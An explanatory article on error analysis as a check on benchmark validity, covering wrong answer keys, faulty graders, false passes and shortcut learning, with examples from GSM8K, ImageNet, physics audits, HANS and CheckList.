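# Error analysis of model failures as a check on benchmark validity

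## What Bean et al. recommend and how an error analysis is done

Error analysis means gathering the test questions that an AI system got wrong, working out what happened in each case, sorting the failures into categories and reporting how common each category is. Developers usually do this to find out how to improve the system, but it can also expose faults in the test. For example, a language model may lose marks because the answer sheet is wrong, or because it gave the right answer in a format that the scoring program could not read.

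A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use the score as evidence for a claim about what a model can do. Each question or task is an item. The ability in the claim, such as mathematical reasoning, is the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about that construct. Psychologists developed construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 article by Cronbach and Meehl.

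GSM8K is a widely used mathematics benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the model has to work out how many each person gets (six). The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and only the final number is scored. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, breaks GSM8K into three parts. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the answer key.

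Results usually appear as an aggregate score, here the percentage of items correct, which doesn't distinguish between causes of error. A model marked wrong on the problem about Beth's cookies may have reasoned badly, multiplied incorrectly, or been graded against a faulty answer key (Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2% of problems are broken).

### The recommendation and its checklist

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six machine-learning and language-technology conferences. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then kept 445. For each paper, the reviewers filled in a codebook, a standard form with questions on how the authors defined the construct, chose the tasks, scored the responses and justified their claims. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. For example, only 16.0% used uncertainty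 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Bean et al. make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the construct (which Bean et al. call the phenomenon), measure only that construct, build a representative dataset, acknowledge the limitations of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistical methods to compare models, conduct an error analysis, and justify the benchmark's construct validity.

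Bean et al. give a short checklist for error analysis. Benchmark authors should analyse common failure modes qualitatively and quantitatively, which in practice means reading individual responses and then counting how often each failure mode occurs. They should also investigate whether the failures correlate with confounders, which are skills or conditions outside the construct that affect the score. If so, they should identify and discuss any scoring bias that the analysis reveals. The version in the paper's appendix adds a fourth item, which is to run experiments or propose new directions to improve models' scores on the benchmark.

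Output format is a typical confounder. Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an article for general readers, that many benchmarks require JSON, a structured data format. A model that is bad at producing JSON could look incapable of a wide range of other tasks.

If a benchmark measures its construct well, models should fail it mostly because they lack that construct, and their errors should point to useful research on it. Bean and colleagues therefore take failures that show a lack of the construct as a sign of high validity. If the failures have other causes, the benchmark may need revision to make it more precise. This second inference is stronger than the first. If twenty failures trace back to a faulty answer key, those twenty items are clearly flawed, but finding twenty genuine reasoning mistakes doesn't show how the model got its other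 answers right.

The review does not report how often benchmark authors follow this advice. Its published codebook lists every field the reviewers filled in, and none concerns error analysis. The recommendation is therefore supported by the argument above and a few examples, whereas the advice on statistics is supported by a count.

### What failures on GSM8K looked like

GSM8K is one of those examples. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics but note that the GSM8K paper contains no error analysis. Cobbe and colleagues, who wrote the paper, did remark that arithmetic mistakes were a common source of error, and they gave their models a calculator, but they published no categories or counts of errors.

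In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) read 50 randomly chosen failures of LaMDA 137B, a Google model that they had prompted to write out its reasoning. They sorted the failures by the repair each would need. A calculator alone would have fixed 8%. Another 16% had sound reasoning but a wrong number in an equation, and 22% were missing one step. The remaining 54% needed substantial rewriting, almost always because the model had misunderstood the problem.

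The small share of failures caused by arithmetic alone matters for validity because arithmetic was the obvious confounder. It accounted for only four failures in fifty, although another 34% of the failures contained calculation errors alongside other mistakes. Misunderstandings of the question are harder to classify. Cobbe and colleagues describe the difficulty of GSM8K as a mixture of interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. Misreading a problem is a failure in the construct being measured if the claim is that a model can solve grade-school word problems, but it is arguably a confounder if the claim is about logical reasoning in general. Under the second claim, more than half of the failures may reflect something other than the construct. Analysts therefore need to define the construct before they categorize the failures, since the same counts support the first claim and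 weaken the second.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) did the kind of error analysis that the fourth checklist item describes in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*. They gave GPT-3 a random sample of 100 GSM8K problems, with an instruction to think step by step, and it failed 46: seven through calculation errors, 12 through missing steps and 27 through misunderstanding. They then wrote a longer prompt that told the model to extract the relevant numbers, make a plan and calculate carefully. Failures on the same problems fell to 39, with five calculation errors, seven missing steps and 27 misunderstandings. The counts are small, and chance may explain part of the fall. But the number of misunderstandings did not change, which nobody could have learned from the rise in accuracy on the full test set, from 56.4% to 59.3%.

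Bean and colleagues cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) as an example of an error analysis by a benchmark's own authors. Phuong and colleagues repeated the trials and found that the highest scores came from responses the models were unlikely to produce. The models could solve the tasks, but were unlikely to do so on any given attempt. A single run would have recorded most of these cases as failures, which a reader could easily have mistaken for inability.

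Counting errors by category may not be enough to show that a confounder affected the results. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) used statistical tests to look for one in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that contains 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with new names and numbers. The benchmark's creators found that 25 models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

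Długosz and colleagues noticed that the variants tended to contain larger numbers. For each question, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the integers in the text, so a problem containing 10 and 1,000 has a load of 1 + 3 = 4. They then fitted a regression that predicts a correct answer from this load, whether the question is an original or a variant, and the baseline difficulty of the underlying problem. Only eight of the 20 open-weight models they re-ran showed a statistically significant change on the variants, and number size accounted for the significance in four of those. For five of the eight, the effect also lost significance under all four alternative prompt formats they tried. Losing significance does not show that an effect is absent, but it leaves much less reason to blame the models' reasoning.

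Sometimes a count of failures suggests that a confounder is minor. In *PlanningBench* (2026), a set of planning tasks, format violations made up 0.7% to 3.4% of each model's classified failures, while wrong calculations or assignments made up 60.9% to 83.5%. However, these shares leave out blank responses.

### The procedure

The checklist does not explain how to do the reading and counting. Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) give useful guidance on both in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*. They wrote for researchers in natural language generation (NLG), who build systems that produce text, such as match reports from sports data, but most of their steps also apply to benchmark responses.

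Before reading any responses, analysts write down their goal and the errors they expect, ideally in a public preregistration, because expectations can lead them to overlook other kinds of error. Then they choose a sample. Random selection is the least biased method, but analysts find more errors per hour of reading if they choose hard inputs, low-scoring outputs, or inputs that target one property of a system, as the behavioural tests in CheckList (2020) do. The choice matters when checking a benchmark because only a random sample, or a reading of every failure, can show what share of failures comes from each cause. The sample should exclude cases that the developers examined while building the system, as they have probably fixed those already.

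The annotators see the outputs in random order, without knowing which system produced each one. Preferably, they are not among the study's authors. They first identify errors, which requires choosing a unit, such as a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. On a benchmark with right-or-wrong scoring, the failed item is the natural unit, though one response can contain several mistakes. More annotators will catch more errors at this stage, and a smaller, well-trained group can then categorise them.

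Analysts can derive categories from theory or from the errors themselves, or adapt an existing scheme. They write guidelines that define each category, with examples and borderline cases, and revise them over several pilot rounds. Some errors will still fit two categories. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of a match report that credits player A with two points, when A scored one and player B scored two. The mistake could be in the number or the name. Analysts can split such an error between the categories, count it in both, list ambiguous cases separately, or set an order of preference in advance.

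Van Miltenburg and colleagues also warn that annotators cannot reliably tell from the output alone how an error came about, and advise them to describe what is wrong in the text, not the system's inner workings. A validity check has to go further, because calling something a confounder is a claim about causes. An annotator who sees malformed JSON knows that the format broke, but may not know whether the model could have solved the problem. Running the item again with a looser format would help to show whether it could.

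At least two annotators should label the same items, or a large enough subset of them, so the analysts can measure agreement. The usual statistics, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, correct for agreement expected by chance. In the final report, the analysts tabulate the frequency of each error type and the agreement scores, discuss what might explain both, and share the guidelines and annotations.

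Few researchers in the field were doing error analyses at the time. Van Miltenburg and colleagues first set out to compile a general list of error types from published papers, but gave up for lack of material. They then checked the papers at three text-generation conferences, counting only those that presented a system with text as its output. None of the 16 suitable papers from 2010 contained an error analysis, compared with one of 20 from 2015 and four of 35 from 2020. More than half of the papers didn't mention any errors in the output. Likely reasons include tight page limits and the ease of getting papers accepted without the extra work. The figures end in 2020 and cover papers about systems, so they don't show what benchmark authors do today.

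### A worked example

Suppose that an invented benchmark has 200 word problems and instructs the model to return each answer in JSON. A model gets 150 right and scores 75%. Two annotators read all 50 failures and sort them into three groups by cause. They agree on 43, or 86%. Annotators who picked among three categories at random would agree a third of the time, so the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which Bean and colleagues used to check their own reviewers, comes to (0.86 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.79. The annotators discuss the other seven cases and settle on these counts:

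| Cause of failure | Failures | Share of all items | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key or grader | 20 | 10% | The key has 16 where the right answer is 18 |
| Output format | 10 | 5% | The answer is right, but the model wrote a sentence in place of JSON |
| Construct | 20 | 10% | The model left out a step |

The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a response counts as correct. The 20 cases in the top row are false failures, in which the model gave an acceptable response but a faulty key or grader caused it to be marked wrong. In the format cases, by contrast, the model did break an instruction. If a grader rejects "1,600" because the key has "1600", and the instructions never mentioned commas, the case belongs in the top row.

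The 75% score does not distinguish this model from one whose 50 failures were all reasoning mistakes, yet the two cases need different responses. Here the benchmark's developers have 20 items to repair. They also have to decide whether producing JSON is part of what they want to measure. If it is not, they should accept other formats or test that skill separately. Only the 20 cases in the bottom row show that the model lacks the ability being measured, and on Bean and colleagues' reasoning only those count in favour of the benchmark's validity. The scoring may also be biased, because a second model that writes its numbers without commas would avoid some of the false failures and rank higher without reasoning any better.

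The counts do not justify adding the 20 false failures back and reporting a higher score, because nobody has read the 150 passes. Some of those may be false passes, where a wrong response matched a wrong key. Wei and colleagues looked for a related problem on GSM8K by reading 50 of LaMDA's correct answers, and found only one that had reached the right number through faulty reasoning. They thought this was much more likely to happen on multiple-choice questions, where a guess has a fair chance of being right. To correct the score on the invented benchmark, its authors would have to check the keys of all 200 items, repair the grader and score every response again.

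## Failures caused by wrong answer keys and faulty grading

Faulty items are overrepresented among a model's failures because a wrong answer key turns a correct response into a failure. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of which have a wrong key, and models rarely give the key's wrong answer. A model that can solve 60% of the problems fails 380 of the 950 sound items and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, so faulty items make up about 12% of its failures. A model that can solve 98% fails only 19 sound items but still fails nearly all of the faulty ones, which now make up about 72% of its failures. A grader that rejects correct answers has the same effect. Reading failures is therefore an efficient way to find defects, especially as models improve.

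### Wrong labels among failed images

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this concentration on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that image classifiers sort into 1,000 classes. The label on each photograph serves as its answer key. People have relabeled all 50,000 images in the validation set twice, so Guo could count the wrong labels among the images that classifiers failed. The formula is

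θ = πc / f

where θ is the share of failed images that have a wrong label, π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of all wrongly labeled images that end up among the failures, and f is the share of all images that the classifiers failed. The product πc gives the wrongly labeled failures as a share of all images, and dividing by f converts this into a share of the failures.

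According to the relabeling that Guo mainly relies on, 11.1% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong. In one group of 66 classifiers, every classifier failed on the same 3.8% of images, and 61% of those images have a wrong label. The classifiers therefore all failed on about a fifth of the wrongly labeled images (0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21), compared with under 2% of the correctly labeled ones. On each of the other wrongly labeled images, at least one classifier gave the wrong label and was scored as correct.

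Wrong labels make up a smaller share of the failed images when fewer classifiers have to fail. A single classifier, ResNet-50, failed on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Guo found that each time the share of failed images halved, the share of wrong labels among them grew by a factor of about 1.4. This is a problem for developers who build hard benchmarks by keeping only the items that current models fail. They want difficult images with correct labels, but only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers failed on were correctly labeled pictures of a single object.

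Some benchmarks built this way avoid the problem. ImageNet-A consists of photographs from the web that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. For Guo's study, one annotator checked 200 of its images without seeing any model's output, reached a decision on 140, and judged 10% of those to be mislabeled, compared with 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole. The 10% is a rough figure, because the 60 undecided images could put the true share anywhere from 7% to 37%. When Guo applied an approximation of ImageNet-A's selection rule to ImageNet's own photographs, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%, so the rule does seem to select mislabeled images. A plausible reason for ImageNet-A's lower share is that its creators had people pick out clear, single-object images afterwards.

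### Questions that every model misses

The same pattern appears in text benchmarks. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared twelve language models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. One question asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of how well patients manage daily activities, is an adequate measure of stroke outcome on its own. The key's answer is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

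Nananukul and Kejriwal then had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys without seeing the twelve models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every key the auditor faulted. Of the 107 keys, 65 failed both checks. The reviewers judged 18 of them wrong and one outdated, found an equally defensible alternative for 22, and considered the other 24 questions ambiguous or flawed. They found no fault with the keys for 60 randomly chosen questions that all twelve models had answered correctly.

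The comparison with those 60 questions makes it unlikely that the auditor faulted questions indiscriminately. But no clinician checked the results, and the auditor, itself a language model, may make the same mistakes as the models whose failures it reviewed. Removing the faulted questions, along with 60 others on which the leading models disagreed, raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking.

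Agreement among models is weak evidence that a key is wrong when the models could share a mistake. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 of 48 runs on a problem about effective gravity returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have replaced a correct key with an incorrect one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used agreement only to decide which keys to check. The researchers compared the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly with the original exam materials. They found two wrong keys. The other questions were either hard or impossible to answer as posed, for example because they depended on an image.

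The share of failures caused by defective questions also depends on which failures analysts count. *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation of models in Korean, attributes only 342 of 5,808 incorrect responses, or about 6%, to defective questions, and most of the rest to missing knowledge. It counts individual wrong responses, whereas the 107 medical questions were ones that every model had answered incorrectly. A high defect rate among questions that every model fails is weak evidence of the rate among ordinary failures.

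### An audit of physics benchmarks

Leading models have scored poorly on several physics benchmarks, although physicists who use them report strong abilities. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a study led from Yale, recruited physicists to find out why. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. They assigned each failure to one of three causes:

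- **Benchmark error:** the question or the reference answer is defective.
- **Grader error:** the question and reference answer are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it.
- **Model error:** the question and reference answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.

In one PHYBench problem, the grader failed to recognize an answer equivalent to the reference. Three identical balls sit on a smooth surface with a rope around them, a fourth ball rests on top, and each ball has weight P. The model gave the tension in the rope as P/(3√6), while the reference answer was (√6/18)P. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives P√6/18. But the grader compared the form of the two expressions and gave the model zero.

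The physicists also found plain mistakes in reference answers. For a question about the apparent angles between stars, the reference solution had the right algebra but gave −√2 as the final answer instead of 2 − √2.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Model error | Grader error | Benchmark error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
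| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 250 | 12 | 95 | 143 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures, or about 5%, were model errors. Grader errors were most common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use fixed rules to compare answers. They were rare on HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, where a language model helps with the grading. This suggests that better graders would fix most of the false failures on some benchmarks but very few on others. (OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks have also found defects.)

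The other 95% included some incorrect responses. Reviewers checked the question and reference answer first, and recorded a benchmark error if either was defective, regardless of the model's response. A model's bad reasoning about an ambiguous question might therefore not appear in the table.

Two people reviewed 196 of the failures and chose different causes for 56, which a third review settled. Most of these disagreements were over whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, and neither answer counts as a model error. In 22 cases, however, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. That is nearly twice the final count of 12 model errors, so this count is less certain than the finding that most failures had other causes.

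HLE-Physics, the physics portion of an expert-written test called Humanity's Last Exam, had the most benchmark errors. After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The first score covers all 202 original questions, and the second covers the 116 that remained after Ansari and colleagues removed 86 defective ones. The model had repeatedly failed every removed question, because Ansari and colleagues gave it up to five attempts at each question and reviewed only those it failed every time.

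Removing questions that a model failed raises its score whether or not the questions are defective. If the model had also failed all 86 in the separate runs used for scoring, dropping them alone would have raised its accuracy from 47.3% to about 82%. The conclusion that the questions were bad therefore depends on the physicists' judgments about each one, and the higher score is not independent evidence for it.

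### Finding suspect items from patterns of results

Expert review is slow, so some researchers use statistics to decide which items to read. Models with high overall scores should do better on each item than models with low scores. If the weaker models pass an item and the stronger ones fail it, the key may contain a plausible wrong answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple filter of this kind, which kept a question only if a strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points above a weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it.

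Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a more formal version. They start with a table that has a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 for each pass or failure. One of their measures is the item-total correlation,

r = Cov(X, S) / (σ_X σ_S)

where X is the column of results for one item, S is the list of the models' total scores, Cov is their covariance, and σ_X and σ_S are their standard deviations. If a benchmark measures a single ability and the total score captures it fully, r should be positive for every item. A low or negative value is a reason to read the item.

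For their expert reviews, Truong and colleagues used a related measure, based on how strongly the results on each item correlate with the results on the others. They selected the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, reviewers confirmed defects in 42 of the 50. In one GSM8K problem about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so success depended partly on notation and not just on mathematical ability.

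The method needs results from many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. It can also flag a sound item that tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. If every model fails an item, the results don't vary and the correlation is undefined, so analysts have to review those items separately.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analyzed results from 114 models on 20,986 items. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the probability that a test-taker passes an item from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item. Land and Bikel fit two curves to the results for each item. In one, the chance of matching the key approaches 100% as ability rises, and in the other it approaches zero. They then calculate

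Δℓ = ℓ(0) − ℓ(1)

where ℓ(0) and ℓ(1) measure how well the curves that approach zero and 100% fit the results (each is an average log-likelihood, so higher is better). A positive Δℓ means that stronger models tend to move away from the answer in the key, and the method flags the item.

Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabeled, counting only clear mislabels and correct labels. However, the language model GPT-5.4 made these judgments by weighing assessments from several strong models, so the percentages partly measure whether strong models agree. Land and Bikel acknowledge this, and point out that on some hard items weak models guess while strong models choose the same tempting wrong answer. Such an item looks the same in the results as one with a bad key, so they treat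 a flag only as a reason for review.

### False passes

Wrong keys produce false passes as well as false failures. With both expressed as shares of all items,

true accuracy = reported accuracy + false failures − false passes

An audit that covers only failures can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it misses wrong answers that were marked correct. Its corrections therefore always raise the score, even if the two kinds of error cancel out.

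Guo measured the effect on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier classifier had misclassified, by rescoring the portion that comes from ImageNet in two ways. Lenient scoring accepts both the original label and the classes that the relabeling found in each image, so it can only turn failures into passes. It raised the best model's accuracy by 8.0 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only the classes that the relabeling found, so it can also turn passes into failures. It raised the same model's accuracy by 1.0 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the confidence interval for the gain included zero.

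The starting scores differ because strict scoring covers only the 87% of these images that contain an ImageNet class. On those images, the model gained credit for 26% of its original errors and lost credit for 13% of its original successes. It had more successes than errors, so it gained about 9 points and lost about 8. Someone who audited only the failures would have seen only the 9-point gain and concluded that the benchmark seriously underrated the model.

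False passes also help some models more than others. Land and Bikel found that one reward model, a model trained to score responses, matched the suspect keys on 78% of the items their method flagged, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but the results don't show which. An audit of the model's failures would not uncover this advantage.

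The physics audit has the same gap, because nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers that the runs on the four benchmarks produced alongside the 250 failures. False passes may be less common on these benchmarks than on ImageNet-Hard, since a model is unlikely to derive the exact wrong formula in a key, although it could have memorized a published mistake.

CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory and one of the other two benchmarks in the study, allows a fairer comparison because experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them. They found defects in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. With the same grading method, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and removing one question cannot explain a rise that large. Some of the repairs supplied missing assumptions, which may have made those questions easier. But the corrected keys applied to passes as well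 as failures, so false failures probably outnumbered false passes on this benchmark by a wide margin.

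## Failures that reveal shortcuts and untargeted skills

Even when a benchmark has a correct answer key and a reliable grader, a model may answer many items correctly by using a shortcut, a strategy that doesn't require the ability the benchmark targets. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example from image classification. A network that recognizes monkeys in ordinary photographs may label a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training photographs tended to appear with people.

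A network that labels animals in photographs can rely on the animal or on its surroundings. Both lead to the same label on most photographs, so accuracy doesn't show which one the network uses. They lead to different labels only on unusual photographs, where a network that relies on the surroundings fails. Someone reading the failures might notice that several show animals next to human belongings, and suspect this shortcut. To test this, they would collect new photographs of the same kind and check whether the network makes the predicted mistake.

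An error category invented after reading a set of failures needs to be tested on new items, because it will fit the failures that suggested it. Suppose an analyst reads 40 failures on a comprehension test and finds a negation in 30 of them. The analyst could also have noticed long passages, unusual names or large numbers, and with so many candidates, some feature is likely to stand out by chance. Negation may be just as common among the items the model passed, which the analyst can check by counting. It may also occur mainly in long passages that are hard for other reasons. To rule out the effect of length, the analyst can write new pairs of items that differ only in the negation. If the model does equally well on both versions, negation does not explain the failures.

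### Word matching in sentence inference

McCoy and colleagues ran a test of this kind on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right by understanding the grammar, or by assuming that a sentence implies any statement made from its words. "The actor paid the judge" does not follow from "The actor was paid by the judge", but a model that relies on word matching would still answer "yes".

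They tested this strategy and two narrower ones. A model might accept any unbroken stretch of the original sentence, and so conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced. Or it might accept any complete grammatical unit, and conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

The suspicion that models relied on word matching came mainly from the training data, not from a list of failures. MNLI, a standard dataset with about 393,000 training pairs, contained 2,158 examples that supported word matching and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation and the second did not, so a model could have handled them with another shortcut, such as answering "contradiction" whenever that pattern appeared.

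McCoy and colleagues therefore used templates to generate 30,000 new sentence pairs, called HANS. The shortcuts give the right answer on only half of the pairs. All four models they tested did well on ordinary MNLI items, and the best, Google's BERT, scored about 84%. On HANS, the models were nearly always right when the shortcuts worked, but on the other pairs their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although random guessing would have given 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and the object.

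This lopsided pattern is better evidence of a shortcut than a low overall score would be. If the sentences were just difficult, the models should have made mistakes on both kinds of pairs. Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored similarly on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first (75%) and pairs where it didn't (77%).

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had only memorized the templates, the researchers repeated the experiment with some sentence types left out of the added examples. BERT handled several of the missing types but scored 0% on passive examples in which the first sentence implied the second, probably because the added examples included only passives in which it did not. BERT may have replaced one shortcut with another, and it took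 a test on unfamiliar items to expose this.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a general method for writing such tests. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs without looking at its internal structure. CheckList users fill in a grid whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are types of test. The suggested capabilities are vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

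A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. Ribeiro and colleagues built one to test negation in sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. They filled in a template to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food", and Google's commercial model failed on 76.4% of them.

An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing San Jose with Denver in a tweet to an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both tests compare a model's outputs before and after the change, so they need no answer key, but the tester must be right about what the change should do.

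Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment models, mainly in November 2019, and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. They had trained the research models on SST-2, a set of movie reviews. BERT scored 92.7% on SST-2 and RoBERTa scored 94.8%. The table gives failure rates, in percent, for some of the tests.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
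| Neutral statement ("The company is Australian") | Minimum functionality | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Different place name | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
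| Added negative phrase | Directional expectation | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These rates don't estimate how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because many of the sentences come from templates, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates. BERT and RoBERTa did badly on neutral statements because their training data had only positive and negative labels, so those failures reveal little about the models' vocabulary.

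The negation results show that a benchmark can fail to reveal a weakness even when it includes relevant examples. About 18% of the SST-2 validation examples contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of these correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. Yet both models failed some very simple negation tests. Other words in a review may often give away its sentiment, allowing a model to classify it correctly without handling the negation.

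CheckList tests also exposed shortcuts in duplicate-question detection and reading comprehension. BERT and RoBERTa scored about 91%, above human accuracy, on a benchmark for deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Ribeiro and colleagues kept a question's first word and names, had a language model rewrite the rest to change the meaning, and paired the result with the original. BERT still labeled 30.0% of these pairs as duplicates, and RoBERTa 32.8%, which suggests they relied too heavily on matching names. In reading comprehension, a version of BERT read sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to say who the doctor was. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time when the man was.

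In the first of two user studies, Ribeiro and colleagues spent about five hours with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment model in the table. The team already tested the model on public benchmarks and on its own sets of examples, including some for negation. Its members thought of roughly 30 new tests, and the group had time to implement about 20. The team found many previously unknown bugs and said it would adopt CheckList. Finding so many bugs in a model that customers had used extensively is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so some of them might have turned up in any five-hour testing session.

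The second study did have one. Eighteen people from industry and academia, all with at least intermediate experience in language processing, had two hours to test BERT on the question-pair task. Six received no guidance, six received the list of capabilities, and six received the list plus tools for generating examples from templates. They wrote only minimum functionality tests and rated the severity of each bug from 1 to 5. The averages per participant were:

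| | No guidance | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. The templates greatly increased the number of examples but added less than one serious bug per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance with groups of six. Participants rated the bugs they had found themselves, but a new user who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

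CheckList users write tests before they see any failures, whereas error analysts start from a model's failures on a benchmark. Error analysis can therefore reveal problems that nobody anticipated, but only if the benchmark contains items that trigger them. CheckList can find problems that the benchmark misses if someone thinks to test for them. An analyst who suspects a shortcut after reading failures can also use CheckList's templates to generate the new items needed to confirm it.

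Passing the tests shows little about behavior they don't cover. The commercial models correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that the models were not unfair enough to fail such simple tests. This is a much weaker claim than saying the models are fair.

### When the failures come from another skill

Failures can also show that a score depends heavily on a skill other than the one people want to draw conclusions about. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 544 prompts that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related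 prompts. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbolic tasks.

The small gains from extra reasoning suggest that many errors occurred when the models read the images. If the models had seen the images correctly and then reasoned carelessly, more reasoning should have helped roughly as much as it did on text. However, the gains might also be small because the models didn't use the extra reasoning to look at the images again.

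Whether this counts against the benchmark depends on the claim it is used to support. Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure how reliably models handle elementary tasks in both pictures and text, so visual mistakes count as real failures. The results support the claim that leading models are still inconsistent at simple visual tasks. They give much weaker support to the claim that the models lack common sense or reason unreliably about easy problems, because a model may fail by misperceiving the picture. A company that processes only text would need the text results separately.

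The 73% share of mistakes that were visual depends partly on how many of the prompts involve images and on how Kelly and colleagues chose the prompts, so the results don't show that visual mistakes make up the same share of the models' mistakes in everyday use. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

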